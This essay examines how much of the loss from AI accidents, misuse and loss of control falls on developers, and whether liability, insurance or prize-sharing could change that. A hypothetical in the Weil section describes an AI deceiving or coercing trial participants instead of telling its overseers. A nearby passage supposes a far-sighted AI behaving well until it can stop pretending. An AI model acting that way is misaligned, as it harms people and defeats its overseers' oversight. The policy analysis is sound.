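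Customers are also less likely to leave a company because someone misused its product. Passengers avoided the 737 MAX because they might have been on the next one to crash. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has little reason to cancel when a stranger uses it to plan a crime, because the chatbot is no more dangerous to them than before. Lost business cost Boeing and Cruise far more than fines did, so a developer that keeps its customers after a crime avoids what could have been its largest loss.

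The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may test how much of the rest of the loss a developer has to pay. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed her mother and brother at home and then five students and an educational assistant at a school, before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the year before because of violent content, but had not told the police. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that staff and students from the school sued the company and Altman in September, after seven suits by victims' families. The total is now 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

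British Columbia premier David Eby blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI for leaving mediation and said the province intended to join the litigation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the claims two weeks later. At $10 million per life, the eight deaths amount to a loss of $80 million, not counting harm to the injured or the witnesses. OpenAI would owe $8 million if the court held it responsible for a tenth of that loss, and only its own legal fees if the court dismissed the claims.

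Plaintiffs have a stronger case when the AI encouraged or assisted the user. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then drew up a "personalized plan" for killing him.

When AI is used for fraud, its developer may not be involved in any lawsuit. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arup bore the loss, and no maker of the software used to create the fakes is known to have paid any of it.

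Multiplying the chance that the AI's role is discovered, the chance that the developer then has to pay, and the fraction of the damage it has to pay gives a rough estimate of the average share. If each of these is 10%, the developer bears 0.1% of the total loss. If each is 30%, it bears about 3%, and if each is 50%, 12.5%. A range of 0.1% to 10% seems reasonable for violence and fraud, although the inputs are guesses and a single large verdict could change them. Public anger and new regulation would add to the developer's losses, but they would also hurt its competitors.

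### A biological attack that could reach the developer's staff

A murderer or fraudster who uses an AI system rarely harms the people who built it, but a terrorist who uses one to make a contagious virus might. Jones describes the fear that a data centre full of AIs expert in biochemistry could invent a virus ten times as deadly as smallpox. If such a virus spread around the world, the developer's employees and their families would be exposed like everyone else.

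According to Jones, Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States, about 0.3% of those at risk, and more than 7 million worldwide. Suppose an AI company with 5,000 American employees made an equally deadly engineered pandemic possible. Each employee would face a 0.3% risk of death, and on average 15 would die. At the standard value of a life, avoiding that risk is worth about $30,000 per employee. This is a real cost, but it would have little influence on an executive who hopes to win a market worth trillions.

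If a virus killed 30% of humanity, the personal risk to each employee would be a hundred times as high and would probably outweigh almost anything the company could offer. The company's share of the deaths would be no larger, however, because everyone else's risk would rise by the same factor. With 5,000 employees in a world of 8 billion people, it would suffer about 0.00006% of the deaths in either pandemic.

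The financial loss could matter more, even in the milder case. Seven million deaths, valued at $10 million each, come to $70 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most 1.4% of that. A developer could therefore lose everything it has while paying only a very small share of the total, if anyone could prove that its model was responsible. That might be difficult if the attackers had used several models or had died too.

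A terrorist attack planned with the help of one company's model would endanger rival companies' staff as much as its own, so the loss would be partly shared. But refusing to help a terrorist protects nobody if another company's model will do it. A developer therefore has more reason to be careful when only its model is capable enough to help than after several rivals have caught up.

### Who would die if AI escaped human control

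Nobody can sue over an extinction, so the law has no effect on how much of the loss a developer bears. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, each person, company and country would lose everything, but their shares of the deaths would be very different:

| Who makes the decision | Share of all deaths | Share of own stake lost |
|---|---|---|
| One chief executive | 1 in 8 billion | 100% |
| A company with 5,000 employees | 0.00006% | 100% |
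| The United States | About 4% | 100% |
| China | About 17% | 100% |

Counting money as well as lives raises the company's share of the loss, but the share is still small. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. The lives of 5,000 employees are worth $50 billion, and the company itself might be worth $1 trillion, so together they make up about 0.001% of the total. Even this overstates the company's share, because shareholders who died would not also suffer from losing their investment.

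A purely selfish decision-maker cares only about the last column, as the states do in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

A developer's very small share of the loss would be fairly harmless if its share of the gains were equally small, because it would then weigh the risks and benefits in about the same proportion as everyone else. But winning an AI race could make a few people extremely rich and powerful, while the risk of death is the same for everybody, so a chief executive may accept a gamble that nearly everyone else would refuse. A government that cared about all its citizens would still ignore most of the world's deaths, but it would count 4% or 17% of them, tens of thousands of times as many as the company would. It would also have to ask whether ordinary citizens gained enough to justify the risk.

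An AI that seized power but left people alive, or that killed some of them before anyone stopped it, would destroy less than extinction would and might spare some of its developers. The responsible company would struggle to survive as a business in either case, so it still seems likely to lose most or all of its stake.

### What self-interested people would pay to reduce the risk

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much it would be worth spending to lower the risk of extinction if people cared only about themselves. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than the country's annual economic output per person of around $85,000. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit Covid-19, whose mortality was only about 0.3%.

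The right amount of spending also depends on whether it works. In Jones's model it is the product of three numbers:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1% more on reducing it. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by what that person consumes in a year, which is about 180 for an average American. If effectiveness is a cautious 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the product of effectiveness, risk and the value of life is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018. People should then spend about 1.8% as much on safety as they consume.

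Jones's main calculation is less cautious. It again uses a 1% risk, this time over ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of the risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. To allow for uncertainty, Jones runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of output, and it is at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. Raising the maximum risk in the simulations from 2% to 10% raises the average to 20.7%.

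One percent of American output is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones called the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The calculation leaves out future generations and people in other countries, so a government could justify most of this spending by counting only its own citizens.

By the same reasoning, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth $34 trillion to the 340 million people of the United States. It is worth $10 billion to the shareholders of a $1 trillion AI company and $500 million to its 5,000 employees. A selfish company would therefore pay at most about 0.03% of what Americans as a whole would pay for the same reduction in risk, and less if it expected its rivals to pay instead.

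Jones's assumptions also imply roughly how much risk of death a person should accept in return for wealth. In the model, each doubling of consumption closes half the remaining gap to an upper limit on well-being, and an average American is already about 82% of the way there. That person should accept at most an 18% chance of death in return for unlimited wealth. Someone who already consumes a hundred times as much is within 0.2% of the limit, so they should accept at most a 0.2% chance. If billionaires value money in roughly this way, they should accept almost no risk of death to get more of it.

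The result changes if AI could also lengthen life. Someone with 40 years left who could gain another 40 should accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death, if all those years are equally good. In earlier work on whether faster economic growth would justify a risk of extinction, Jones similarly found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Amodei suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI might double the human lifespan. A leader who believes this and expects to die of a disease that AI could cure has a selfish reason to hurry, apart from profit.

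### The probabilities that company leaders give

Leaders of AI companies have spoken openly about the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Earlier that year Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has declined to give a number but says the risk isn't zero. Altman has also warned of extinction without settling on a probability.

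These figures are hard to compare because Amodei's bad outcome might leave many people alive. They also depend on what people do about the risk, and Amodei now thinks the right choices could make it very small. But the figures are as high as many researchers' estimates. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

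If Amodei and Musk mean what they say, money alone can't explain why they keep building AI. By the calculation above, a very rich person shouldn't accept even a 1% chance of death for any amount of extra wealth. Amodei and Musk may hope for a longer life, want to shape the future themselves, or think their own company makes a disaster less likely. The probabilities they state in public may also have little influence on their daily decisions.

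### Why a leader may count less than the whole loss

A company leader who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% might think it would be 24% without his company, and so count only one percentage point against continuing. Jones attributes similar reasoning to AI labs in the interview with Gilson. If the leader also thinks his company is safer than its rivals, what Tan calls the saviour premium gives him a reason to hurry.

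Such beliefs are convenient, since they allow a leader to do what he probably wanted to do anyway, but they aren't necessarily false.

The loss is also smaller if the disaster comes later. In Jones's calculation, a person with 40 years left has 30 to lose if the disaster comes ten years from now, so the value of the lost years falls from $10 million to $7.5 million. Investors discount the future more steeply, and at 10% a year they would value a loss ten years away at 39% of the same loss today. A leader who thinks a disaster would come many years after the race may weigh it against a victory that feels much closer.

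Most people care about their children, their friends and what others will think of them, and some AI developers care a great deal about strangers. These concerns increase the loss that developers would bear in a catastrophe. If someone valued each stranger's life at a millionth of his own, the deaths of 8 billion people would add the equivalent of 8,000 of his own lives to his loss. Even very weak altruism could therefore matter more than the fear of death, provided that it grows with the number of victims. It often doesn't, and a leader can feel much the same about a million deaths as about a billion.

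### The three risks compared

The ranges in this table are rough. They combine the figures above and apply to a developer that cares only about its own losses. The money estimates for a pandemic and for extinction assume a company worth $1 trillion.

| Risk | Share of the total loss borne | Share of own stake lost | Rivals' loss | Closest model assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 30% to 100% if the company can pay, and less as the damage exceeds its worth | From almost nothing to everything (a third for BP) | Usually small, and some rivals gain, but large if the government restricts the whole industry | Private loss |
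| Misuse | 0.1% to 10% for violence and fraud, at most about 1.4% for a pandemic like Covid-19 | Little for most crimes, possibly everything after a pandemic | Little for most crimes, the same danger to life in a pandemic | Outside loss, with some shared loss in a pandemic |
| Loss of control | About 0.001% for a company in an extinction, 4% of the deaths for the United States | Everything | Everything | Shared loss, plus an outside loss that is far larger |

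## Whether liability can make developers bear more of the loss

Legal liability can make a firm bear losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. If a courier firm's van injures pedestrians, a court can order the firm to compensate them, and a firm that expects this has more reason to check its vans' brakes. The effect on AI developers could be large. In the extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers' safety effort tripled when they bore even a tenth of a large loss to outsiders.

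But in the bridge crash, the courier firm caused harm that far exceeded the firm's value. The crash also destroyed the firm, so a court would find nothing left to collect.

### A firm can't pay more than it owns

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if they can't pay the full damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects the care people take to prevent accidents. Someone who owns $30,000 treats an accident with damages of $100,000 the same as one with damages of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million can lose no more than that, so it may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm, and may also spend too little on making the plant safe.

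Even the largest AI companies are judgment-proof if the disaster is bad enough. The stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. A disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion at $10 million per life. Anthropic could pay at most 17.5% of that, and less than 9% if the disaster halved its value. Its shareholders would lose no more if a hundred million people died than if one million did. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which uses the same death toll of one million, points out that a company facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

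Liability adds even less if a company's only asset is its AI project, because the disaster already destroys that asset and leaves nothing to pay damages with. In the extended model, unlimited liability can raise two developers' safety effort from 0.25 to about 0.58 if each has other assets worth half the prize. If they have no other assets, their effort stays at 0.25.

A company like Google has more to fear from a lawsuit than a start-up does, because it has a profitable business to lose. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) writes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay damages of $20 billion. Trout expected smaller start-ups to go bankrupt and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion, and has since grown enough to pay $20 billion, though not trillions.

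The effect of liability also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that a company's inability to pay full damages is less of a problem under negligence.

Suppose that spending $3 billion on safety would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 10% to 5%. The spending is worthwhile because it prevents $5 billion of harm on average. But a company worth $50 billion won't do it under strict liability, because it can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss falls by only $2.5 billion. Under negligence, the same spending frees the company from liability. That saves it 10% of $50 billion, or $5 billion, so it spends the money. In this example, a company would need to be worth at least $60 billion to spend the money under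 strict liability, but only $30 billion under negligence.

However, a court has to know which precautions were worth taking. That is hard when AI developers disagree about what makes a system safe and victims have to prove what went wrong inside the company.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

The American law professor Gabriel Weil favours strict liability. According to a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), his plan adds insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. Weil proposed these damages, which courts award on top of compensation, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) because most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. Courts would instead make developers pay for that risk in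 smaller cases that reveal it.

Weil gives an example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. An AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and can't find enough volunteers honestly. Instead of telling its overseers, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. If releasing this system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil wants the developer to pay a millionth of the value of human extinction, divided among the cases. One plaintiff's punitive damages would be

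*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub>/*E*<sub>A</sub>).

*N* is the expected harm that courts could not compensate. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. The *E* terms are elasticities, which measure how much the risk of catastrophe falls when precautions reduce the small harm. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the small harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. *E*<sub>P</sub> is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average for all the compensable harms.

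If all human lives are valued at $80 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million risk of losing them makes *N* $80 billion. Suppose the total expected compensable harm is $200 million and one patient suffers harm worth $2 million. The patient would receive 1% of *N*, or $800 million, if the elasticity is average, and $400 million if it is half the average. A developer that prevents most of the small harms still owes $80 billion, divided among fewer plaintiffs, unless it also makes a catastrophe less likely.

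If there is only a 10% chance that any warning case ever occurs, the awards have to total $800 billion when one does, or the developer will pay too little on average. Weil suggests estimating *C*<sub>T</sub> from the harm the system has done, which would leave out this correction for the chance that no warning case occurs.

The judgment-proof problem also returns for large risks. Even if a warning case were certain, $1.75 trillion would pay for an extinction risk of only about 1 in 46,000. A 1% risk would cost $800 trillion. Still, a rule that could bankrupt a trillion-dollar company over one bad drug trial would be a powerful deterrent, since such trials are much more likely than extinction.

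However, liability could give companies strong incentives to eliminate warning shots without doing much to prevent the catastrophe, as Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would therefore give the elasticities a lot of weight, but nobody has measured them. Warning cases may also be rare, and the most dangerous systems may produce the fewest, because an AI that understood its situation and planned far ahead could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Weil suggests that the system in the drug trial may have given itself away because it had narrow goals or a short time horizon.

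Juries would also have to estimate *N*. Weil proposes using tests of what a model can do and tends to do, then adding up the expected harm from each route to catastrophe. This gives a lower bound, since the tests can miss some routes. American constitutional law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, but the patient in the example would receive 400 times the compensation.

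### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward damages that person could not have paid. If a law required full cover, a company with a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss would pay roughly $1 billion a year, however little it owned.

Compulsory liability insurance makes companies more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are. Suppose a utility worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover. If inspections and staff training don't affect its premium, it may skimp on them. Without insurance, it would at least have its own $200 million at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also finds that compulsory insurance can make companies more or less careful, depending on what the insurer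 can see. It also considers letting only companies with enough assets do dangerous work, which can exclude some that ought to be allowed to operate.

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could audit developers, refuse to cover reckless ones and pay for safety research. But critics have found insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged policyholders to hide information. Trout also estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. That is 0.2% of a $10 trillion loss, and under Weil's formula it would cover the damages for creating a one-in-four-million risk of extinction.

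Ordinary policies also exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the economy has hardly any insurance against an AI catastrophe. Trout wants a law that makes the leading developers insure specifically against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer they own jointly. The law would forbid a developer to use an insurer it owns alone, since the risk would then stay with that developer.

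### The nuclear model

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the most direct parallel to advanced AI. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation to the public after a nuclear accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover. Each plant site has $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to as much as $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge.

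If an accident at a plant with one reactor did $15.5 billion of damage, the plant's owner would contribute about 1%, its insurers about 3%, and the owners of the other 94 reactors the remaining 96%. The owner could also spread its payment over more than six years. So the law turns an outside loss mostly into a shared one, which gives the owner less reason to take care than a private loss of the same size would. Sharing the loss does give owners a reason to watch each other. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect its plants. The owner of a damaged reactor also loses the reactor, regardless of liability law.

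The law protects the industry as well as the public. The companies pay nothing beyond the $16.3 billion, and Congress decides whether victims get further help. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage, while the limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limits an unjustified subsidy, and supporters answer that victims can count on being paid. No American accident has yet exhausted the first layer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the payments for Three Mile Island at about $71 million, including legal costs.

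European countries also combine private and public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists the minimum layers under the Paris Convention as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries jointly. The paper warns that a similar scheme for AI could face disputes over what counts as an AI incident. An AI scheme would also have far fewer contributors. Six AI companies would each have to promise about $167 billion to create a $1 trillion fund, which would cover a tenth of a $10 trillion loss.

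### Tan's two remedies

In Tan's model, the cost of a shared disaster cancels out of the decision to deploy first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers two ways to change that decision. The first is a private liability, which the deploying player alone pays after a disaster. Because the other player doesn't pay it, it doesn't cancel. If the winner takes everything and the liability is *Z*, players deploy once the AI's value exceeds

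(*I* + (1 − *p*)*Z*)/*p*.

With the earlier numbers (an investment cost *I* of 1, a probability *p* of 0.8 that the AI is safe, and a disaster cost *D* of 10 for each player), the liability has these effects:

| Liability *Z* | AI value at which players deploy | What that value corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | Deploying to stop the rival |
| 10 (*D*) | 3.75 | A player without a rival would break even |
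| 20 (2*D*) | 6.25 | The two players together break even |
| 100 | 26.25 | Everyone breaks even, if outsiders lose 80 |

A liability of *D* is enough to eliminate Tan's suicide region, the range in which players deploy at an expected loss, because Tan defines that range by the break-even point of a player facing no liability. Tan concludes that a liability of 2*D* eliminates the region, but that amount also makes a player wait until deployment is worthwhile for both players together. Neither figure includes losses to outsiders. To protect them too, the liability has to equal the whole loss, including the deploying player's own share, because the player's own loss doesn't affect its decision in this model.

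No court could collect damages after an extinction, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money beforehand. They would put it in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Up to the amount deposited, this also solves the judgment-proof problem, where a developer can't pay the damages it owes.

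In Tan's formula, however, the liability is due only after a disaster, while the proposed deposit is lost for certain. The deposit can therefore be much smaller than the liability. With a 20% chance of disaster, forfeiting a deposit of 4 has the same effect as a liability of 20.

Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. Tan thinks the scheme would work best for disasters that people survive, although even a partial deposit would help. A developer that expected to dominate the world might give up the deposit. A wrongly certified developer would keep its money, so the scheme, like licensing, depends on the quality of the safety tests.

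The second remedy is to share the prize. Players wait until deployment is worthwhile for both of them if the one that comes second receives a share of

*S* = (1 − *p*)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − *p*)*D*).

This share is 40% when *D* is 10 and about 49% when *D* is 100. At that share the deploying player also breaks even, so it no longer has to choose between two losses. But sharing the prize gives the players no reason to consider losses to anyone else. With *D* at 10 and an outside loss of 80, they would still gain from deploying an AI worth 7, although everyone together would break even only if it were worth 26.25.

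### Pledging the prize in advance

A windfall clause is a pledge to give AI profits to good causes. One large advantage it has over liability is that the winner pays out of its winnings and needs no other assets. In the version Bova and colleagues propose, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to give up its prize while its rivals keep theirs.

If all the firms pledge to donate the entire prize, they no longer care who wins, and they all choose total safety. Each is then certain to get whatever value it places on the donation, whereas without the pledge it would have a chance of winning the prize in a race that may well end in disaster.

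Firms can gain from such a pledge even if they value a donated dollar at well under a dollar. In a fairly mild race, with two firms, *m* = 2 and enmity of 0.5, they gain if they value it at about 60 cents or more. In the more dangerous race with *m* = 0.5 and full enmity, where the firms will learn each other's capabilities, 8 cents is enough. The firms expect so little from the dangerous race that they lose hardly anything by giving up the prize.

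A pledge can also work after a leader has emerged. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.2, and all the firms value a donated dollar at 60 cents. If the firms pledge 87% of the prize, the leader's best choice is total safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.65. A leader far enough ahead to choose total safety without a pledge gains nothing by signing.

It is difficult to make the winner pay. Bova and colleagues mention that a firm with enormous AI profits might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. They argue that firms would rarely want to abandon the pledge during the race, but this does not show that the winner would hand over the money afterwards. Every competitor must also sign the pledge, so a single foreign company could block it.

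### The law in December 2026

EU law is about to become stricter. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats developers of software, including AI, as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Victims must still prove that the product was defective, but courts can presume a defect when the technology makes it too hard to prove. A manufacturer can generally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, and AI companies may find this defence useful.

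The directive lets people claim compensation for injury and damaged property, but not for money that an AI loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates the difference with JPMorgan, which makes customers bear any losses its AI agent causes. The directive also protects only individuals, and covers only products on the market or in use. A company like Hugging Face, which was attacked by AI agents that a developer was testing, could not claim under it.

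A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over an AI developer's negligence, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Incidents with AI agents then renewed calls for a law, and in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

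The United States has no general law on AI developers' liability, so most claims depend on each state's ordinary injury law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value. New York's similar RAISE Act allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law gives victims a new right to sue. California's AB 316 could matter more to victims, because it bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

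American courts have not decided whether a chatbot is a product. If it is, strict liability would be easier to apply. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character.AI go ahead, but the company settled before trial. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits against OpenAI also raise the question of what a developer owes when a user commits the crime. Florida's attempt to hold Sam Altman personally liable is unusual because it could reach assets beyond the company's own. Shavell suggests personal liability and criminal penalties as remedies when a company is judgment-proof, since a manager can go to prison even if the company has no money.

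### The case against strict liability

Strict liability can keep useful products off the market. Suppose a medical AI brings $10 billion of benefits, including $2 billion for its developer, and does $3 billion of harm even with every sensible precaution. Society would gain $7 billion, but if the developer had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $1 billion and wouldn't release the product. Under a negligence rule, it would take the precautions and release it. One Green politician told Stanciuc's outlet that "if a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". That is a good argument for strict liability for faulty chargers, but a weaker one for products that save many more people than they harm.

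Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil (2024) responds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should come first because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. Shavell's analysis gives some support to both sides. A safety rule works even on a company that couldn't pay damages, but it is limited by what the regulator knows, and a company that obeys it pays nothing for the remaining risk.

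Rivals abroad may be beyond the reach of either. The European directive partly addresses this by making importers liable for foreign manufacturers' products, but that doesn't help with a government project or a model that people download for free. In the extended model, when only one of two developers faces a private loss, a disaster is less likely, but the other developer wins most of the races.

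The result is similar in Tan's model. If only one player faces a liability of 2*D*, it won't try to deploy first until the AI is worth 6.25. The other player can therefore wait until the value reaches 3.75 instead of deploying at 1.25. One-sided liability makes the race safer in both models, but it makes the foreign rival more likely to win, which a government may fear almost as much as the disaster.
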